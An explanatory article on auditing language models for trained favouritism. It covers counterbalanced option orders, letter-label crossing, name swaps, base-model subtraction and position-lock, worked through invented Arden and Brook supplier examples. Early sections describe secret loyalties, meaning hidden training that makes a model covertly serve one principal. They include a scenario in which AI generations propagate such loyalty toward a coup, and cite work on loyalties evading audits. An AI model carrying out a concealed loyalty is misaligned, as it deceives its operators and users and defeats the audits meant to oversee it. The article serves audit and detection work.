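# Separating a language model's trained favouritism from its default answer habits: counterbalanced prompts, name swaps and base-model adjustment

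## Why can a model seem to favour someone without having been trained to?

When a language model compares suppliers, recommends products or summarises political disputes, it may put one name ahead of another. If the same name comes out ahead more often than its merits explain, the model shows favouritism. Someone may have trained it to do so, but the same pattern can also come from the order of the options, the phrasing of the question, or a preference the model had before the suspected training began. To tell these causes apart, researchers show the options in every order, change only the name in the question, and subtract the answers of a model that never had that training.

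### Fine-tuning and the two meanings of "base"

Developers first pretrain a language model on a very large, general collection of text. They then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Instruction tuning is a common kind of fine-tuning that turns a text predictor into an assistant that answers requests. In an audit for favouritism, the fine-tuned model is the one under test, and the auditor suspects that its extra training gave it a preference. The base model is the checkpoint, or saved copy, from which that extra training began.

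Papers differ in what they mean by a "base" model. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) uses the term for models that have only been pretrained. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) uses it for Qwen-2.5-Instruct, a chat model that was already instruction-tuned before Lamerton and Roger trained it further. An auditor usually needs the second meaning, because a comparison with a pretrained-only model would mix the effects of the suspected training with those of instruction tuning.

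### Secret loyalties and why auditors look for them

The principal, a term used in the study of secret loyalties, is the person, company, state or group that an auditor suspects a model of favouring. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* (Kwon, Lamerton and colleagues, 2026) says a model has a secret loyalty when someone has intentionally caused it to advance a specific actor's interests and the operators, auditors, users and other affected parties do not learn of this in regular operation. This definition excludes openly documented loyalties. In *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, the paper behind that agenda, Kwon and colleagues say that governance, market pressure and public scrutiny may be able to deal with open loyalties.

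Military staff now use models on classified networks, and models write production code and increasingly automate the development of their own successors, so covert influence over a model is very valuable to a malicious actor. Forethought's April 2025 report *AI-Enabled Coups* describes the worst case, in which the head of an AI company directs an AI workforce to make the next generation of systems secretly loyal, and each generation then builds the same loyalty into the next.

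A secret loyalty has a specific beneficiary, so auditors can ask a question containing the suspected principal's name, swap in a comparable name, and see whether the answers differ. Counts of answers don't measure intention or concealment, so this test can detect only something narrower, a targeted loyalty, which is a trained tendency to favour one particular principal more than comparable ones.

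"The model favours X" is a claim about one model's answers. Showing that training made it favour X requires comparing the model before and after that training. Showing that the training singled out X also requires comparing X with others like X. If a company fine-tunes a model on business advice and the model afterwards prefers large suppliers to small ones, the training has made it favour each large supplier without singling out any of them.

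In July 2025, users found that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, consulted Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI called the behaviour unintended and attributed it to information the model had about its origin. If that account is right, the model gave special weight to Musk's opinions without having been trained to.

To check whether a test for loyalty works, researchers need models whose loyalties they already know. They therefore make model organisms, which are models deliberately given a particular trait. Lamerton and Roger trained theirs to be loyal to one politician. They also got loyal-looking answers from models without that training, and in one variant the loyalty spread to similar politicians.

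### What goes into a single choice

Much of the testing uses a forced choice, a question the model must answer by picking one of the listed options. The question's template is its fixed wording, with slots for the names and options. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) showed models two product cards matched on price, rating and specifications, said that a customer wanted to buy a product of that kind, and told the model to reply with only "Left" or "Right". Forced choices are easy to count, but they make a model pick something even when it has no reason to prefer either option, so small influences can decide the answer.

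A model can seem to favour someone because of position bias, a tendency to pick an option because of its place in the list. In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had five models choose between pairs of first names and showed each pair in both orders. A model without position bias would pick the first-listed name half the time. Claude Haiku 4.5 picked it 82% of the time and GPT-5 Mini 51%. When the options were names of fictional cities, GPT-5 Mini picked the first-listed one only 39% of the time. A correction that suits one model or subject may therefore be wrong for another.

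Larger models resist position effects better when a question has a right answer. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026), the small model Qwen3-1.7B lost 56.9 points of accuracy when the correct answer moved from (A) to (B), and the effect shrank as models got larger. But a test for favouritism has no right answer. The auditor matches the options so that only the names differ, which is when order can influence the choice most. In *Advertising to Agents* (2026), a set of experiments on how models choose between software tools, the first-listed tool's share was 72 percentage points higher in two of the models when the two listings were identical. For one of those models, the gap fell to zero when a stated limit meant that only one tool could do the job.

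Label bias is a tendency to pick an option because of its letter or number. A model might favour "A" simply because that token is common in written English. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that position and label usually change together, so an experimenter who moves the correct answer from A to D cannot tell whether the model reacted to the letter or the position. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026), which offered models as many as 160 candidates, separated the two by reversing the index numbers. The models still concentrated on the early candidates, so order seems to have caused most of the bias in that setting. Short lists with lettered options may behave differently.

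The wording of a question can also make a model seem to favour someone. Blumer and colleagues asked their question in 50 paraphrases and found that the answers varied between paraphrases by more than chance would explain. Some shifts were easy to understand, such as the model choosing the alphabetically earlier of two names when asked which it would "put first". Others had no obvious explanation. Wording can also change the strength of another bias, as commands seemed to produce a stronger lean towards the first-listed option than other phrasings did. An apparent preference that comes from wording, format or order is called a prompt artefact.

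The model may also have had a real preference, called its baseline tilt, before the suspected training began. In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) listed one real skincare brand alongside nine fictional ones, with the same rating, price, review count and ingredient description for all ten. Three commercial models, from three different developers, recommended the real brand in all 670 valid trials. An auditor who saw only one of those models might have suspected a paid arrangement. Chu and Hou attribute the result to the models defaulting to a familiar name when nothing else separates the products. Consistent with this, a rating advantage of about 0.075 stars was enough for a fictional brand to win half the time. A tilt can have even less to do with merit or fame. Four of the five models in Blumer and colleagues' study preferred first names that begin with a vowel, which won about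 three quarters of their comparisons against other names.

Fine-tuning can then shift preferences in ways its designers did not intend. Itzhak and colleagues studied cognitive biases, systematic errors of judgement like those found in people, and scored each on a scale from -1 to 1. After instruction tuning, the score for the certainty effect, an excessive preference for sure outcomes, rose from 0.09 to 0.17 in the model T5 and fell from 0.00 to -0.13 in OLMo. They then fine-tuned each model on the other's instruction data. Across 32 biases, the resulting models resembled those with the same pretraining more than those with the same fine-tuning data. Repeating the same fine-tuning with a different random seed also changed the scores somewhat. Leanings towards named companies or politicians may not follow the same pattern, but the study gives good reason to expect that much of what a fine-tuned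 model prefers was present before fine-tuning, and that some of what changed is a side effect.

Finally, sampling noise can look like favouritism. Models usually answer with some randomness, so the same test gives different counts on different runs. In runs of 100 independent answers, a model with no preference between two options will pick a given one between about 40% and 60% of the time in 19 runs out of 20. Actual runs can differ by far more. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 took the first-listed text 11% of the time in one run and 49% in another run of the same test on the same day. That gap may well have causes besides random sampling, which a single run would not have revealed.

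The controls divide these sources among them as follows.

| Source of the choice | Control that addresses it |
|---|---|
| Position | Counterbalancing: every option appears equally often in every position and under every label |
| Label | Counterbalancing, provided that it varies labels as well as positions |
| Wording | Entity swap: the same prompt again with only the name changed, so that a control entity (a comparable name) stands in the principal's place |
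| Baseline tilt | Base-model adjustment: the fine-tuned model's score minus the base model's score on the same prompts |
| General effect of fine-tuning | Comparison with a matched control (a model fine-tuned in the same way on the same kind of data, but without the preference), or with the change for a control entity |
| Targeted effect | None: this is what the other controls are supposed to leave behind |
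| Sampling noise | Repeated runs and a stated margin of error |

### An invented example: Arden and Brook

The suppliers Arden and Brook are invented, as are all figures about them. A company has fine-tuned a model to help with purchasing, and an auditor suspects that the fine-tuning made it prefer Arden. Using a single template, the auditor names both suppliers, gives no information that distinguishes them, and instructs the model to answer with one of the names.

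Influences on a choice do not add up neatly in percentages. An influence that raises the probability of a choice from 50% to 73% cannot add another 23 points when the probability is already 90%. Analysts therefore convert the probability p into log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1-p). A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, 73% has log-odds of about 1, and 27% about -1. Log-odds have no upper limit, so analysts can add separate influences together. In Blumer and colleagues' statistical model, each feature of a name multiplies the odds of that name winning, which is equivalent to adding log-odds.

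For the invented suppliers, the auditor's model of a choice is:

log-odds of choosing Arden over Brook = tilt + shift + s × position

The tilt is the preference for Arden that the base model already had. The shift is whatever the fine-tuning added to it, targeted or not. The position term is the strength of the pull towards the first-listed option, and s gives its direction: +1 if Arden stands first and -1 if Arden stands second. Labels play no part, since the model answers with a name, and wording stays the same throughout. The invented values are these:

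| Invented model | Tilt | Shift | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.5 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Fine-tuned model | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.0 |

Fine-tuning has strengthened the position effect here as well as the preference, which can happen in practice. In *Writing-Zero* (2025), a model built to judge pairs of texts clearly favoured the second text after one stage of fine-tuning, and a later stage of training brought its choices close to an even split.

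Now suppose that the auditor always lists Arden first. For the invented fine-tuned model, the tilt (0.5), shift (0.8) and position effect (1.0) add up to 2.3, which corresponds to odds of about ten to one, or a probability of 91%. The auditor sees only the 91%, and so can't tell that position contributes the most. An invented model with the same tilt, no shift and a position effect of 1.8 would also choose Arden 91% of the time. So would one with the same tilt, a shift of 1.8 and no position effect, and so would one that was never fine-tuned but had a tilt of 1.9 and a position effect of 0.4. Ten thousand more answers with Arden first would make the estimate of 91% more precise but would not help the auditor distinguish between these models.

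## How does showing the options in every order remove position bias?

The auditor can find out how much of the invented model's 91% comes from position by asking the same question again with Brook listed first. Nothing else in the prompt changes, so any difference between the two rates beyond sampling noise comes from order.

### Splitting the answers into content and order

Let p1 be the rate at which the model chooses the target, here Arden, when the target stands first, and p2 the rate when it stands second. Suppose each rate has a content part, which is the same in both orders, and an order part, which helps the target in first place and hurts it equally in second place:

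p1 = content + order

p2 = content - order

Adding the two lines cancels the order part, and subtracting one from the other cancels the content part:

content = (p1 + p2) / 2

order = (p1 - p2) / 2

For the invented fine-tuned model, p1 is the 91% from before (log-odds of 2.3). With Arden second, the tilt and the shift still add up to 1.3, but the position term now subtracts 1.0, which leaves 0.3, or 57%. The content part (the average) is therefore 74%, and the order part is 17 percentage points. Position bias alone can't produce that average. A model with no preference between the suppliers would average exactly 50% however strong its position bias, because first place would help Arden in one order and Brook equally in the other.

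The second order also separates the invented models that looked identical while Arden always stood first:

| Invented model | Arden first | Arden second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tilt 0.5, shift 0.8, position 1.0 | 91% | 57% | 74% |
| Tilt 0.5, no shift, position 1.8 | 91% | 21% | 56% |
| Tilt 0.5, shift 1.8, no position effect | 91% | 91% | 91% |
| Never fine-tuned, tilt 1.9, position 0.4 | 91% | 82% | 86% |

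Swapping the order can't separate tilt from shift. A hypothetical model with a tilt of 1.3, no shift and a position effect of 1.0 would also give 91% and 57%. The auditor would need to subtract a reference model's results to distinguish it from the fine-tuned model.

### Why averaged percentages understate a preference

With no position effect, log-odds of 1.3 would make the invented fine-tuned model choose Arden 79% of the time, so the 74% average is too low. This happens because percentages have less room to rise near the top of the scale. First place lifts Arden from 79% to 91%, a gain of 12 points, while second place lowers it to 57%, a loss of 21. Because the loss is larger than the gain, the average falls towards 50%.

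The stronger the position bias, the closer the average falls to 50%. If the same invented model had a position effect of 0.4 instead of 1.0, it would choose Arden 85% of the time in first place and 71% in second, an average of 78%. An auditor comparing the two versions' averages would find a four-point gap, although both versions prefer Arden equally. With a position effect of 5, the rates would be 99.8% and 2.4%, and the average 51%. The model would then be close to position-lock, where it chooses the same position whichever supplier is listed there and the average looks neutral.

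Averaging the log-odds avoids the problem. The average is (2.3 + 0.3) / 2 = 1.3 for the first version and (1.7 + 0.9) / 2 = 1.3 for the second. Half the difference between the two log-odds gives the position effect, which is 1.0 for the first version and 0.4 for the second.

Statistical models of paired choices can do the same for many comparisons at once. In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied where people want an advertisement to appear in a chatbot's answer. Their model gives each placement a strength and includes a term for presentation order. Ignoring ties, the log-odds of choosing Version A over Version B equal the logarithm of A's strength, minus the logarithm of B's, plus a constant for any advantage A gets from its place in the pair. This is the equation used for the invented suppliers, with the difference in log-strength replacing tilt plus shift.

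Log-odds estimates are very noisy when a model almost always picks the same name, unless the auditor can read the model's probabilities directly. If a model picks Arden in all 100 answers, its observed log-odds are infinite. Analysts commonly add half an answer to each side's count, which gives about 5.3 here, but a single answer for Brook would lower that to about 4.2. The auditor should also convert each template's rates to log-odds before averaging across templates, since pooling the answers first brings the shrinkage back. Two rates can always be fitted exactly by one content part and one order part, so the auditor cannot use them to test whether position adds the same amount in both orders.

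### Telling position from label

In the Arden template the model answers with a name. Many tests ask for a letter instead, and the first option is nearly always A. *PageRecall* (2026) tested a system that answers questions from scientific literature. Over 50 multiple-choice questions, the system answered A 8 times, B 8 times, C 12 times and D 22 times. It might have preferred the letter D or the last place in the list, and a single ordering could not distinguish the two. The developers asked each question in three arrangements, moving the option texts while the letters stayed in place, and took a majority vote. Accuracy rose from 84% to 92%, though only four answers changed and D still won 20 times. Three arrangements can't put each of four options in every position, so some of the habit may have survived.

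Moving the texts under fixed letters balances position and label together, which is enough if the auditor only wants to remove them. To measure them separately, the auditor has to cross order with label. Suppose that the invented fine-tuned model now answers with a letter, and that its pull of 1.0 towards the first option consists of 0.6 for first place and 0.4 for the letter A. There are four prompts, with these log-odds of choosing Arden:

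| Invented example | Arden has the letter A | Arden has the letter B |
|---|---|---|
| Arden first | 1.3 + 0.6 + 0.4 = 2.3 | 1.3 + 0.6 - 0.4 = 1.5 |
| Arden second | 1.3 - 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.1 | 1.3 - 0.6 - 0.4 = 0.3 |

The four cells average 1.3, which is the preference for Arden. The rows average 1.9 and 0.7, and half their difference is the position effect, 0.6. The columns average 1.7 and 0.9, and half their difference is the label effect, 0.4. An ordinary lettered list supplies only the top-left and bottom-right cells, so it can't separate the position effect from the label effect.

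*Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (2026) used this kind of crossing. The researchers presented pairs of questions in both orders, and for two question sets they also labelled the first answer option A in one version and B in the other. Before pooling the results, they converted the letter probabilities back to probabilities for the options themselves, because otherwise the pooled figure would measure the model's preference for certain letters.

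The same crossing can balance things other than letters. *When Specifications Conflict* (2026) tested whether models that write code follow the documentation or the tests when the two conflict. For each pair of conflicting behaviours A and B, the documentation called for A and the tests for B in half the prompts, and the reverse in the other half. Each version appeared once with the documentation first and once with the tests first, so each pair needed four prompts, and each model answered 268 in total. This design kept a preference for behaviour A, or for whichever source came first, from being mistaken for a preference for documentation. The prompts also did not give either source authority over the other.

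Researchers still disagree about whether letters or positions matter more. In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tested 20 models and measured how much accuracy varied with the letter of the correct answer. For GPT-3.5 on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, the standard deviation across letters was 5.5 points. Shuffling the letters, so that B could label any position in the list, only reduced it to 5.1. It fell to 1.0 when they removed the letters and had the model write out its chosen option. They concluded that letters caused most of the bias, although several models, such as LLaMA-30B, still had a pronounced position bias when the letters were removed.

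Later evidence is less consistent. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, reviews this literature and describes the size of option bias as well established but its direction as disputed. In *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026), Tang, Duan and Cai had models write multiple-choice questions and found that removing the option letters moved the correct answers towards first place. Writing questions is a different task from answering them, but the result suggests that an unlabelled list may not be neutral. Removing letters can also reduce accuracy. *GYROval* reports losses of 2.1 points on MMLU and 7.0 on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning. An auditor who balances both position and label doesn't need to know which habit a given model has.

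### Designs for more than two options

With k options there are k! possible orders (k × (k - 1) × ... × 1), but rotating the list uses only k of them. Four options A, B, C and D give the orders ABCD, DABC, CDAB and BCDA, in which each option appears once in each position. Statisticians call this arrangement a Latin square. If the labels stay attached to the positions, each option also gets each label once. To show every option in every combination of position and label, the auditor repeats each rotation under k different labellings.

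| Options | Rotations | Rotations crossed with labels | All orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 6 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 24 |
| 5 | 5 | 25 | 120 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 3,628,800 |

These numbers are counts of different prompts for one template, before any repetition. Zheng and colleagues found that other sets of k orders that pair each option with each letter once reduced bias about as well as simple rotation.

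Rotation leaves one imbalance, which matters when the auditor compares two particular options. In the four rotations above, A comes before B three times out of four, and they are adjacent in all but the last. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka found in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions* (2023) that such details changed answers, with order swaying GPT-4 most when its two most likely answers were far apart in the list. Adding the reverse of each rotation makes A come before B exactly half the time and brings the total to 2k prompts.

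For an even number of options, k, a Williams square balances position with only k orders. It is a Latin square, so each option appears once in each position. Each option also directly follows every other option exactly once and comes before it in half of the orders. *Sixteen models, fewer than two voices* (2026) used a Williams square to offer models ten therapeutic frameworks for each of 15 case descriptions. Every model saw the same ten orders three times each, which made 30 runs per case and 450 per model.

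### How one order turned 65% into 95%

*Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, version 3, November 2026) corrects an error of this kind in the study's first version. The study concerns a small network, called the evaluator, that reads the internal activations of the language model Ouro-2.6B-Thinking as the model processes two replies to the same request, then predicts which reply a person preferred. The data come from HH-RLHF, a collection of conversations in which people marked the better of two replies.

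Version 1 reported that the evaluator was right 95.2% of the time in a test where the preferred reply always came first. Kirin reran the test on all 8,552 test pairs and got 94.9%. When the preferred reply always came second, accuracy fell to 19.2%. The evaluator chose the first reply in both orders for 75.8% of pairs. By subtraction, it was right in both orders for about 19% of pairs and wrong in both for about 5%.

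The evaluator gives each ordered pair a score, and a positive score means that it picks the first reply. Write s(c, r) for the score with the preferred (chosen) reply first, and s(r, c) for the score with the rejected reply first. The two parts are then:

content = [s(c, r) - s(r, c)] / 2

order = [s(c, r) + s(r, c)] / 2

The signs are reversed from the supplier example because this score measures support for the first reply, whereas p1 and p2 measured support for Arden. The order part averaged 1.5 times the size of the content part, and the mean of the order part was +1.26. When Kirin counted a pair as correct if its content part was positive, accuracy was 64.7%. Picking the longer reply succeeds only 52.9% of the time, so the evaluator had learned something about people's preferences, but much less than claimed in version 1.

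To check for order effects in version 1, Kirin swapped the replies in 100 pairs and found a correlation of -0.94 between the scores before and after. This showed that the evaluator responded to content, but it could not reveal a constant bonus for the first reply, because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change a correlation. If content contributes d to a pair's score and order always contributes b, the two scores are d + b and -d + b. Across pairs, these have a correlation of exactly -1 whether b is 0 or 100.

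The bonus had also led Kirin to misread the training. The table gives accuracy after each epoch, or pass through the training data:

| Epoch | Preferred reply always first | One random order per pair | Both orders averaged | Mean order part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.0% | 61.4% | 63.7% | +0.53 |
| 2 | 94.9% | 57.1% | 64.7% | +1.26 |
| 3 | 88.6% | 61.1% | 65.0% | +0.83 |
| 4 | 67.0% | 65.1% | 65.3% | -0.04 |
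| 5 | 63.0% | 65.1% | 65.3% | -0.12 |

Version 1 attributed the peak at epoch 2 to a learning-rate schedule that happened to stop training at the right moment. The peak disappears when both orders are used, because it came from a preference for the first reply that rose and then fell.

The study covers one model family and one dataset, and its evaluator is a small network attached to a language model, so the size of the error may differ for models that answer in words. But the same arithmetic applies to any test that always puts the target in the same position.

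### Why random order is weaker

Many experimenters show each item once, in an order chosen at random. At epoch 2, Kirin's evaluator would have scored 57.1% that way, against 64.7% with both orders. For a pair with a content part of 0.5 and an order part of 1.26, the score is 1.76 when the preferred reply comes first, and the evaluator is right. When the preferred reply comes second, the score is 0.76, which is still positive, so the evaluator wrongly picks the first reply. With a random order, the evaluator gets this pair right half the time, while with the average of both orders it always does. Randomising balances the order bonus across pairs but doesn't remove it from any one score. The replies also came in random order during training, and the evaluator still learned to favour the first one.

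If an auditor only wants the overall share of answers for Arden, random order gives the right figure on average, 74% for the invented model, but it adds noise. In 100 randomly ordered prompts, Arden could come first 60 times, which would raise the expected share to 77%, or 40 times, which would lower it to 71%. Asking 50 times in each order removes this source of error without requiring more prompts. It also gives a separate p1 and p2 for each template, which the auditor needs to average log-odds and to find the prompts whose answer changes with the order.

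### Position bias in recent models

Order effects remain large in capable models when they compare texts. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) gave models a secret word and had them write stories without revealing it. A model then read two stories and picked the one written with a given secret word. In trials with a single order, DeepSeek chose "Story 1" 76% of the time and Claude Sonnet 72%, regardless of which story held the secret. Holtzman and West therefore showed each pair in both orders for their reported results. A model that always picks Story 1 scores 50% in this design, the same as one that guesses, so the habit can't lift a score above chance. It can hide real ability, though, and with a habit this strong the reported accuracies of 77.6% for DeepSeek and 70.5% for Sonnet may well be too low.

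Ai and colleagues had eight leading models of 2026 judge pairs of chatbot answers that differed in where an advertisement appeared. Each model could choose Version A, Version B or a tie. When the two answers are swapped, a consistent judge should change A to B and B to A and leave ties alone. The swap error is the share of comparisons in which the judge doesn't do this. It averaged 31.4% across the eight judges, and the lowest was 24.4%. It was higher when the advertisement had no sponsorship label (33.9%) than when it had one (28.9%). Swap error doesn't show which position a judge favours, and it includes inconsistency that would appear even if the judge saw the same order twice.

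Position bias is smaller on questions with a right answer, particularly when models reason before answering. In 2023 Zheng and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning barely helped GPT-3.5. But *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* reports that DeepSeek-V4's accuracy on MMLU varied by 8.1 points with the position of the correct answer when it answered directly, and by only 1.5 points when prompted to think step by step. Models trained to reason at length showed almost no position bias. The improvement was uneven across languages. With the step-by-step prompt, GPT-5.2's accuracy varied by 3.6 points in English and 20.8 in Chinese. A test like the Arden template, which demands a bare name, leaves the model no room to reason, so it probably produces more position bias than ordinary use does.

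Uncertainty seems to explain much of the difference between these results. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka reported gaps of 13 to 75 points between the best and worst orders for GPT-4 and an older model. They used the correct answers to choose those orders, so the gaps are upper limits on the effect of order. They suggested that order matters when a model can't decide between its top choices. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) found a similar pattern in 41 open-weight models on 12 benchmarks. More accurate models changed their answers less often when the options rotated, and changes were concentrated on questions where the two leading options had nearly equal probability. The choice between two matched suppliers is a question of this kind.

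### Estimating the habit and dividing it out

Showing every question in k orders takes k times as much computation as showing it once. Zheng and colleagues proposed a method called PriDe that needs less. It measures a model's bias towards certain letters and places on a few questions, then removes that bias from the rest by calculation. They assume that the observed probability of a letter is proportional to the product of a prior, which is the model's general tendency to choose that letter in that place, and the probability the model would give the option itself without that tendency.

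The method starts with a small share of the questions, such as 5%, and asks each of them in all k rotations. For each letter it averages the logarithm of the observed probability over the rotations. Every option has stood behind every letter once, so the beliefs about the options contribute the same amount to each letter's average, and any difference between letters must come from the prior. Converting the averages back into probabilities that sum to 1 gives the prior for that question:

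prior(letter) ∝ exp(average over rotations of ln observed probability of the letter)

PriDe then averages these priors over the sampled questions. It asks every remaining question only once and divides:

corrected probability of an option ∝ observed probability of its letter / prior(letter)

For 1,000 questions with four options, a 5% sample needs 200 prompts and the other 950 questions need one each, for a total of 1,150 instead of 4,000. The saving shrinks when a company doesn't reveal its model's probabilities, because the experimenter has to estimate them from repeated answers. Zheng and colleagues sampled 100 answers per prompt for GPT-3.5.

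The same calculation works for places in the list. For the invented fine-tuned model, the log-odds of picking the first-listed supplier are 2.3 when Arden is first and -0.3 when Brook is first. Their average is 1.0, so the prior is 73% for first place and 27% for second. When Arden is first, the observed probabilities are 91% for Arden and 9% for Brook. Dividing them by the prior and rescaling gives 79% for Arden, or log-odds of 1.3. With two options, PriDe is the same as the earlier log-odds split, except that it takes the order part from other questions.

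The correction can go wrong when the position effect is borrowed from other templates. Suppose the auditor estimates an effect of 1.0 on some templates and applies it to another on which the invented model's real effect is only 0.4. With Arden first, the corrected log-odds are 1.3 + 0.4 - 1.0 = 0.7, or 67%. With Arden second, they are 1.3 - 0.4 + 1.0 = 1.9, or 87%. The correct figure is 79% in both cases, so the correction understates the preference in one order and overstates it in the other. Zheng and colleagues found that priors carried over reasonably well between subjects but that accuracy could fall slightly when the subjects were very different, and they advised re-estimating the prior in such cases. Preference questions may need even more caution, since Blumer and colleagues found that one model's position bias changed between first names and fictional cities.

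A correction can also balance the totals while individual answers stay unstable. Ok and colleagues show that if every option appears equally often in every position, a common measure of letter bias, the standard deviation of the letters' shares of all answers, equals the flip rate multiplied by the skew. The flip rate is the share of questions on which the chosen option changes with the order. The skew is how unevenly the answers to those questions are spread across the letters. A question whose answer stays on the same option contributes equally to every letter, so only flips can make the totals uneven.

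Two hypothetical models each answer 100 two-option questions in both orders. On 20 questions, the first model picks a different option when the order is reversed, because it answers A both times. The second model does this on 40 questions, answering A both times on 30 and B both times on 10. Both models answer A 60% of the time, but order decides the answer to twice as many questions for the second model.

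In experiments by Ok and colleagues, corrections like PriDe mainly lowered the skew and removed almost no flips. Asking each question in an order and its reverse, then multiplying each option's two probabilities, removed about a third of the flips. Some of that reduction came from the model settling on the same wrong answer in every order. Applying the correction first and then combining the orders reduced both the skew and the flips. So in a test of favouritism, an even spread of letters after correction is weak evidence that order no longer decides the answers.

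Jeong, Kim and Whangbo (2025), in *SCOPE*, measure position bias by sending the model thousands of null prompts, which tell it to choose but offer only random letters, and recording how often it picks each position. In the real test, they remove the labels and place the correct answer in each position with a frequency inversely proportional to how often the model picks that position. Moving correct answers to the positions that Claude 3 Haiku picked least lowered its accuracy from 67% to 53%.

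With n options, a model that chooses purely by position will pick the correct answer at most one time in n under SCOPE. Placing the answer equally often in each position makes that rate exactly one in n, however strong the model's position bias, and SCOPE can lower it further. For example, if a model picks four positions 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the time, it will pick the correct answer by luck 25% of the time under equal placement and 19% under SCOPE.

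This makes SCOPE's placement rule unsuitable for a test of favouritism, which has no correct answer to place. If the rule were applied to Arden instead of a correct answer, it would list Arden more often in the position the model avoids. A hypothetical model with a position effect of 1.0 and no preference between the suppliers would then choose Arden only 39% of the time and seem to favour Brook. Null prompts could still supply the prior for a correction like PriDe's, provided that the model has the same position bias on empty questions as on real ones.

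## When does counterbalancing hide a bias instead of removing it?

Counterbalancing can hide a preference when a model gives the same answer letter whichever option it labels, a habit known as position-lock. Suppose the auditor changes the Arden template so that the model answers "A" or "B", and swaps the suppliers' letters in half the prompts. Let p1 be the rate of choosing Arden when Arden is A, and p2 the rate when Arden is B.

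| Invented model | p1 | p2 | Average | Order part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference, no letter habit | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| Always answers "B" | 0% | 100% | 50% | -50 points |
| Always answers "A" | 100% | 0% | 50% | +50 points |
| Prefers Arden, no letter habit | 95% | 95% | 95% | 0 points |

The average is 50% for the indifferent model and both locked models, but the order part (half the difference between p1 and p2) is different for each.

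A model that always answers "B" picks each name 0% of the time in one order and 100% in the other, whether it would otherwise favour Arden, Brook or neither. The difference between the orders shows the letter habit but can't show any preference the habit hides. Log-odds can recover a preference when the letter habit is strong, but not when it is complete, because the log-odds for the two orders are then minus and plus infinity.

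Many models lock on some questions and not on others. If a model answers a share L of the templates by letter alone, and chooses Arden at rate c on the rest, its average is:

average = L × 50% + (1 - L) × c

Two invented models each choose Arden 90% of the time when they respond to the names (c = 90%). The one that locks on 20% of templates averages 82%, and the one that locks on 60% averages 66%. The second seems to favour Arden much less, but only because it locks more often.

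Even with counterbalancing, a difference in how often order decides the choice can look like a difference in preference. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* reanalyses experiments in which models chose between a human-written and a model-written description of the same item, shown in both orders. In the 27 runs with records of position, the share of items decided by order ranged from 8% to 84%, with a median of 40%. On product descriptions, order decided 72% of Llama 3.1 70B's choices when the model-written text was its own, and 26% when another model had written it. As a result, Llama's own text won 19.5 percentage points less often than other models' texts, as if Llama disliked its own writing. Among items where it made the same choice in both orders, its own text won 1.9 points more often.

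A lock can mislead an auditor who reads a score near 50% as neutrality or compares two scores with different amounts of locking, for example by subtracting one from the other.

### An earlier result from survey questions

In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) put 25 multiple-choice questions from a US Census Bureau survey to 43 models. Every model had a substantial bias related to the letter A, and the smaller ones often gave the same letter for nearly every question. Reversing the options in the question about sex could have made GPT-2 seem to represent a population with far too many women.

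They then averaged each model's answers over the possible orders of the options, or over a sample of those orders when there were too many. To measure how evenly the answers were spread, they used normalised entropy, which is 1 when every option is equally likely and 0 when the model always picks the same one. Models with only pretraining scored close to 1 on every question, including one about whether the person had given birth in the past year, to which most people answer no.

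Instruction-tuned models' answers varied more between questions but were still closer to an even split than to the census. Even GPT-4, which matched people best, was closer to the census on only 6 of the 25 questions. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues concluded that models had seemed to represent certain social groups largely because those groups' answers happened to be evenly spread.

The adjustment showed that answer order and labels had caused most of the differences between the pretrained models. But an even split after adjustment can come from a model with no leaning or from one whose habit of choosing a particular letter hides its leaning, so readers need to see the measured letter bias alongside the adjusted answers.

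### Nine models and 18 dilemmas

In July 2026, researchers examined how this ambiguity affects measurements of a model's values. They wrote 18 workplace dilemmas, each a choice between two values, such as confidentiality and care, and presented them in Korean to nine models that had to answer with one letter. They gave each model each dilemma 40 times, swapping the labels half the time, for a total of 720 draws per model.

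The researchers summarised how firmly a model chose with an extremity index. If P is the share of answers to a dilemma that favour the first value, the index is:

extremity = mean over dilemmas of |P - 0.5| × 2

The index is 0 if the model's choices split evenly between the values in every dilemma, and 1 if the model always picks the same value within each dilemma. A dilemma counted as locked if the model's most frequent letter was the same under both labellings.

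| Model | Extremity index | Locked dilemmas out of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.06 | 18 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.34 | 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.48 | 9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.77 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.78 | 4 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.79 | 3 |
| Grok-3 | 0.79 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.80 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.95 | 0 |

On the index alone, DeepSeek looks almost perfectly neutral. In fact it answered "B" on 95% of draws.

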